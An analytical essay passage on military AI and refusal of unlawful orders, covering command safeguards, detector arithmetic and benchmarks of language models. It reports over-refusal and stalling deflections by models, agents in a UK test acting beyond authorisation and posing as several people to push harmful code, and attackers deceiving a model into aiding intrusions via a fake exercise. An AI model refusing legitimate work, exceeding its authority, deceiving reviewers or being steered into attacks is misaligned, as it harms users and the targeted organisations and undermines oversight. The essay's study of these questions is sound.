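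People watching from outside can't easily tell justified resistance from a malfunction. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article, proposes that accountable people must always be able to prevent, interrupt or contain an AI system's actions outside its authorised scope, within the time the mission requires. A machine that resisted them would fail that standard even if it was right to resist. The article cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to slip harmful code into an open-source project and posed as several people to get it approved. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, the developers' safety filters were off, and a human maintainer rejected the code. Still, it would be unwise to give agents like these official permission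 to obstruct people whenever they judge it necessary.

The limit also helps to define what a machine may report. Reporting to an inspector whom the law has named to receive such messages is part of the machine's job, but writing to a newspaper is an attempt to change the outcome by a route nobody authorised.

At My Lai, Hugh Thompson landed his helicopter to intervene. A machine that may only decline would have had to keep hovering while other units went on killing. This restraint is still worth accepting as long as machines make the kinds of mistakes found in the tests described below.

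### Torges's three safeguards

Torges looks for a model in the control of nuclear weapons, where a handful of people have long commanded overwhelming force. Nuclear states developed three kinds of safeguard that he thinks could carry over to AI forces.

*Integrity of command* ensures that the force acts only on genuine orders. It relies on cryptographic authentication and on securing the systems that carry orders.

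*Containment* limits the damage if someone does get in. No single commander or system can reach too much of the force, and its parts don't share one weakness. *The Pentagon’s freezer mystery holds a warning about military AI*, in the Washington Examiner, gives an everyday example of why this matters. From 26 August 2026, military bases across the United States reported refrigeration failures. At Fort Huachuca in Arizona, every freezer in the base shop went into defrost mode overnight, spoiling the stock. If drones had failed together like this, they could not have covered for one another.

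*Soundness of command* checks the orders themselves, including those from the top. One method is to require more than one party to commit the force, which means pausing for a second person. The other is to let subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as legality.

Commanders have good reason to pay for the first two safeguards, which keep hackers and faulty systems from taking control from them. As Torges points out, they have little reason to accept the third, which restricts what commanders themselves can do.

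He seems right about whoever is at the top, but the incentives are more favourable further down. A president has good reason to want a general's machines to refuse an illegal order, since the order might be the start of a coup against him. The general may want the same of his colonels. Each would accept soundness checks on everyone below him but ask to be exempt himself, so bargaining inside the executive would probably produce a system that checks everybody except the president. That exemption matters a great deal, because an unlawful order from the president would reach the whole force.

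### A million orders

Any machine that can refuse orders will sometimes refuse wrongly. How often it does so depends more on how rare unlawful orders are than on how well the machine detects them.

In an invented example, a force receives 1,000,000 orders, of which 100 are unlawful. A loose detector catches 95% of the unlawful orders and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones. A strict detector catches half of the unlawful orders but wrongly flags 0.001% of the lawful ones.

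| | Loose detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Right refusals | 95 | 50 |
| Wrong refusals | about 10,000 | about 10 |
| Unlawful orders carried out | 5 | 50 |
| Share of refusals that are right | about 1% | about 83% |

A detector that is right about 99% of lawful orders is still wrong in about 99 of every 100 refusals. Compared with the strict detector, it stops 45 more unlawful orders and wrongly refuses about 9,990 more lawful ones, or 222 wrong refusals for each extra unlawful order it stops. That might be acceptable if each wrong refusal delayed a supply truck by a minute and each unlawful order was a massacre, but 10,000 wrong refusals in a battle could lose the war.

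Like the strict detector, the manifest-illegality test lets many unlawful orders through to keep mistaken refusals rare. Calley's judges were thinking about fairness to soldiers. That concern does not apply to machines, but the arithmetic supports a similar rule for them.

The Modern War Institute describes a well-built system as one that strikes a consistent balance between competing risks. Designers can strike more than one such balance, though, by matching the form of objection to the machine's confidence. The machine can refuse orders that the strict detector flags and refer those that only the loose detector flags to a second person.

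How much this adds depends on the reviewer. Suppose the strict detector declines its 50 unlawful orders and the reviewer sees the other 45 among about 10,000 false alarms. If he is so used to false alarms that he stops only 20% of those 45, he still adds 9, for a total of 59. A force that relied on the reviewer alone would need him to stop at least 53% of all 95 unlawful orders to match the strict detector, and the Therac-25 operators did much worse than that.

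The right setting also depends on the kind of order. Few orders to move fuel are unlawful. But suppose that among orders to fire inside the country's own capital, one in ten is. The loose detector's refusals of those orders would be right

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 91\%$$

of the time. A designer could reasonably make the same machine quick to refuse at home and slow to refuse at sea.

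More checks don't necessarily help. Grimal and Pollard want several independent systems to examine each order, each making a single determination. If any one of them can reject the order, their false alarms add up. Ten checks that each wrongly reject 0.1% of lawful orders would together reject about 1%, as many as the loose detector.

The main difficulty with the strict detector is proving that it is strict. If a system makes no wrong refusals in $n$ lawful test orders, its makers can be 95% confident only that the true rate of wrong refusals is below about $3/n$. To show that the rate is below 0.001%, they would need to test the system on about 300,000 realistic lawful orders without a mistake. Even then, the result might not hold in the field. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025)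 warns that AI often fails when conditions differ from those of its training, sometimes in ways a person would think irrelevant. A weapon that its makers tested only in temperate Europe might do badly in the tropics, even if its training data had included the tropics.

### A hundred soldiers and a hundred copies

The same rate of refusal has different effects among soldiers and among copies of one model. Suppose that each of 100 soldiers would refuse a certain unlawful order with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is

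$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

If 100 copies of one model receive the same order with the same information, either all of them refuse or none does. If the probability of refusal is 5%, there is a 95% chance that none refuses.

One refusal rarely stops an order, so this favours people less than it seems to. When Robert Maples refused to fire into the ditch at My Lai, other men fired. If it takes ten refusals to stop the operation, the soldiers stop it about 2.8% of the time and the copies 5%. If it takes fifty, the soldiers practically never stop it, and the copies' rate is still 5%.

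In a group of human soldiers, at least one will almost certainly refuse a doubtful order, and that soldier can report it afterwards or encourage the next one to refuse. Copies of the same AI may all obey, which is a good reason to have them record any doubtful order they carry out.

The other difference is that designers can change the model's 5%. No army has found a way to make nearly all its soldiers refuse to kill prisoners, but a developer who trained a model to refuse 95% of the time would raise the refusal rate of every copy at once. There would then be a 5% chance that the whole force commits the crime. In practice, the copies would act somewhat less uniformly, because drones in different places receive different inputs.

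### What tests of language models have measured

Several teams have recently tested how language models handle military requests. The tests measure three different things, none of which is quite the ability a refusing machine needs.

The first is how often models refuse legitimate requests. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested 31 public models and three military ones on 221 questions. US Army veterans wrote the questions without help from AI, choosing ones that soldiers might commonly ask and that a model might classify as unsafe. The highest refusal rate was 98.2%. GPT-5.2 refused 95.2% of the questions and Claude 4.5 Opus 45.1%. DeepSeek R1 answered more than any other public model, but still only two-thirds.

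The veterans picked questions that models were likely to refuse, so these figures are much higher than the refusal rate for ordinary military work. FitzGerald and his colleagues also work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models and wants them to refuse nothing. But the results show that some widely used models refuse lawful military requests far too often for a soldier to depend on them.

They also counted deflections, in which a model offers generalities or changes the subject instead of answering or refusing. One model did this 21.3% of the time. A deflecting model resembles an officer who says yes and then stalls. It is worse than a model that refuses outright, because the user may not notice that he has no answer.

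The company then altered one of its own models to refuse less. The share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of only 2%. All the questions were meant to be legitimate, so the experiment didn't test whether the altered model would still refuse an unlawful order. The result suggests that whoever controls a model's internal workings can remove much of its reluctance without making it much less useful, which is a problem for anyone relying on refusals that the commander dislikes.

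*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 models knew the rules, using 519 multiple-choice questions based on the American law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations. Accuracy ranged from 81% to 95%, and no model refused more than 1.7% of the questions. Models scored lowest on the treatment of prisoners and on moral reasoning, which a machine able to refuse orders would most need to get right.

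Some of the same model families refused the veterans' questions nearly every time. The results differ mostly because Johns and colleagues had removed violent language from their questions, which left little to trigger a refusal. The test may also be easy. In a sample question about an attack that would kill 15 civilians, the correct answer is by far the longest and most carefully qualified of the three. And like a soldier who passes an exam on the Geneva Conventions but still shoots a prisoner, a model could choose the right answers on a test and still act wrongly.

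Two tests come closer to measuring how models behave. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in 90 simulated conflicts. In each conflict, one model ran all six countries, and each country chose up to three actions a turn for 14 turns. The 30 available actions included strikes on a hospital and a refugee camp. Gemini-2.5 attacked at least one civilian target in 16.7% of its conflicts and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%.

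These percentages make the models' behaviour look worse than it was. Six countries could take up to 252 actions in each conflict, and LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets, or about 1.4% of that maximum. The models are also old now. They chose the strikes themselves while acting as commanders, without being ordered to, so the experiment is evidence about whether machines would *give* unlawful orders but only weak evidence about whether they would refuse them.

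Early in 2026, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models what to do in each of 136 situations drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Three language models scored the answers against checklists written by experts in military law. The compliance score is the share of legal constraints that a model's plan respected. The results below are averaged by type of model.

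| Type of model | Compliance with the law of war | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading commercial models | 88.5% | 12.3% |
| Three large open models | 78.9% | 4.1% |
| Three small models | 34.8% | 1.2% |

The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 92.0%. Most violations happened because a model failed to detect that a legal constraint applied, and models that detected more constraints broke fewer of them. This is mildly encouraging, since that ability tends to improve as models do.

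Refusal and compliance have a correlation of about 0.7 across the nine models, so Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that the two are unrelated. The correlation may only mean that large models do more of both, however, and the situations the models refused are better evidence for their conclusion. All three commercial models refused some drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, and no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the violence and the legal dilemmas were much the same. A model that applied the law of war would not make that distinction, so the refusals probably come from training to avoid controversial topics.

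The scoring has a weakness, because all three models that acted as judges were also among the nine being tested. This is unlikely to explain the gap of more than 50 points between the leading models and the small ones. The gap matters for armies because a drone that has lost contact with its base must judge orders alone, using a model small enough to carry, and small models are currently the least able to do so. When Li and colleagues compressed the small models further to suit such hardware, the weakest one's compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%.

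None of these tests places a model in a chain of command and compares its response to a clearly unlawful order with its response to a nearly identical lawful one. No good public test of this seems to exist. A tester could order a model to sink an armed boat and then to fire on the survivors in the water, and count how often it refuses the first order or obeys the second. The test would need to cover many kinds of order and include commanders who insist, lie or claim an emergency. A model that refused both orders would be as useless as one that obeyed both, so counting only refusals isn't enough to distinguish principled refusal from excessive caution.

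Officials are aware of the gap. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from the National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies, lists as open questions whether autonomous command systems could apply ethical principles reliably under stress or deliberate interference, and how anyone would verify that. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*, already demands "realistic system developmental and operational test and evaluation". Applied to refusals, that would require a test of the kind just described.

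### When the commander controls the facts

Even a machine that applied the law perfectly would need the facts, and it often gets them from the person whose order it is judging. A missile strike on a school is a crime if children are inside and may be lawful if enemy soldiers have taken it over. If the commander tells the machine that the children left yesterday, the machine may have no way to check.

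People have already exploited this. According to the Modern War Institute, an AI developer disclosed in November 2025 that attackers had persuaded a model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The developer said the model then did most of the work of breaking into roughly thirty organisations. An enemy can also deceive a machine without giving it any orders. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that systems that advise commanders could contribute to misidentified targets even where a person remains formally in control.

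Distrusting commanders is no solution. Suppose commanders assure a machine 1,000 times that a building is empty of civilians, and one of those assurances is a lie. If the machine rejected them all, it would avoid taking part in one crime but refuse 999 lawful orders, and the commanders would soon stop using it.

It is better to believe the assurance and record it. An officer who has to state on record that a school is empty can't later claim that the machine misunderstood him, and a prosecutor who finds that he knew otherwise has most of what is needed to prove a case. The record deters only commanders who expect an honest investigation. For strikes that might kill many people, designers could also require confirmation from a source the commander doesn't control, such as another service's surveillance, though this would slow the strike.

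A machine can judge some orders with very little context. No explanation makes it lawful to shoot a person who has surrendered, so a machine that can detect raised hands doesn't need information about why the war began or what the prisoner did before surrendering. Such orders are mostly the manifestly unlawful ones, which gives designers another reason to confine refusal to them. A commander who wanted such an order carried out would have to block the machine's sensors or tell it that the scene was a simulation. Designers can easily defeat the second trick by making the machine refuse in simulations whatever it would refuse in war, since an unnecessary refusal in an exercise harms no one.

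Dividing an order into pieces, as armies do all the time, is harder to guard against. An order to seize parliament could reach one drone as an instruction to watch a bridge and another as an instruction to block a road, and neither drone would have anything unlawful to refuse. Only a system near the top receives the whole order, so the legality check has to happen there, and the people around that system have the most power to switch it off.
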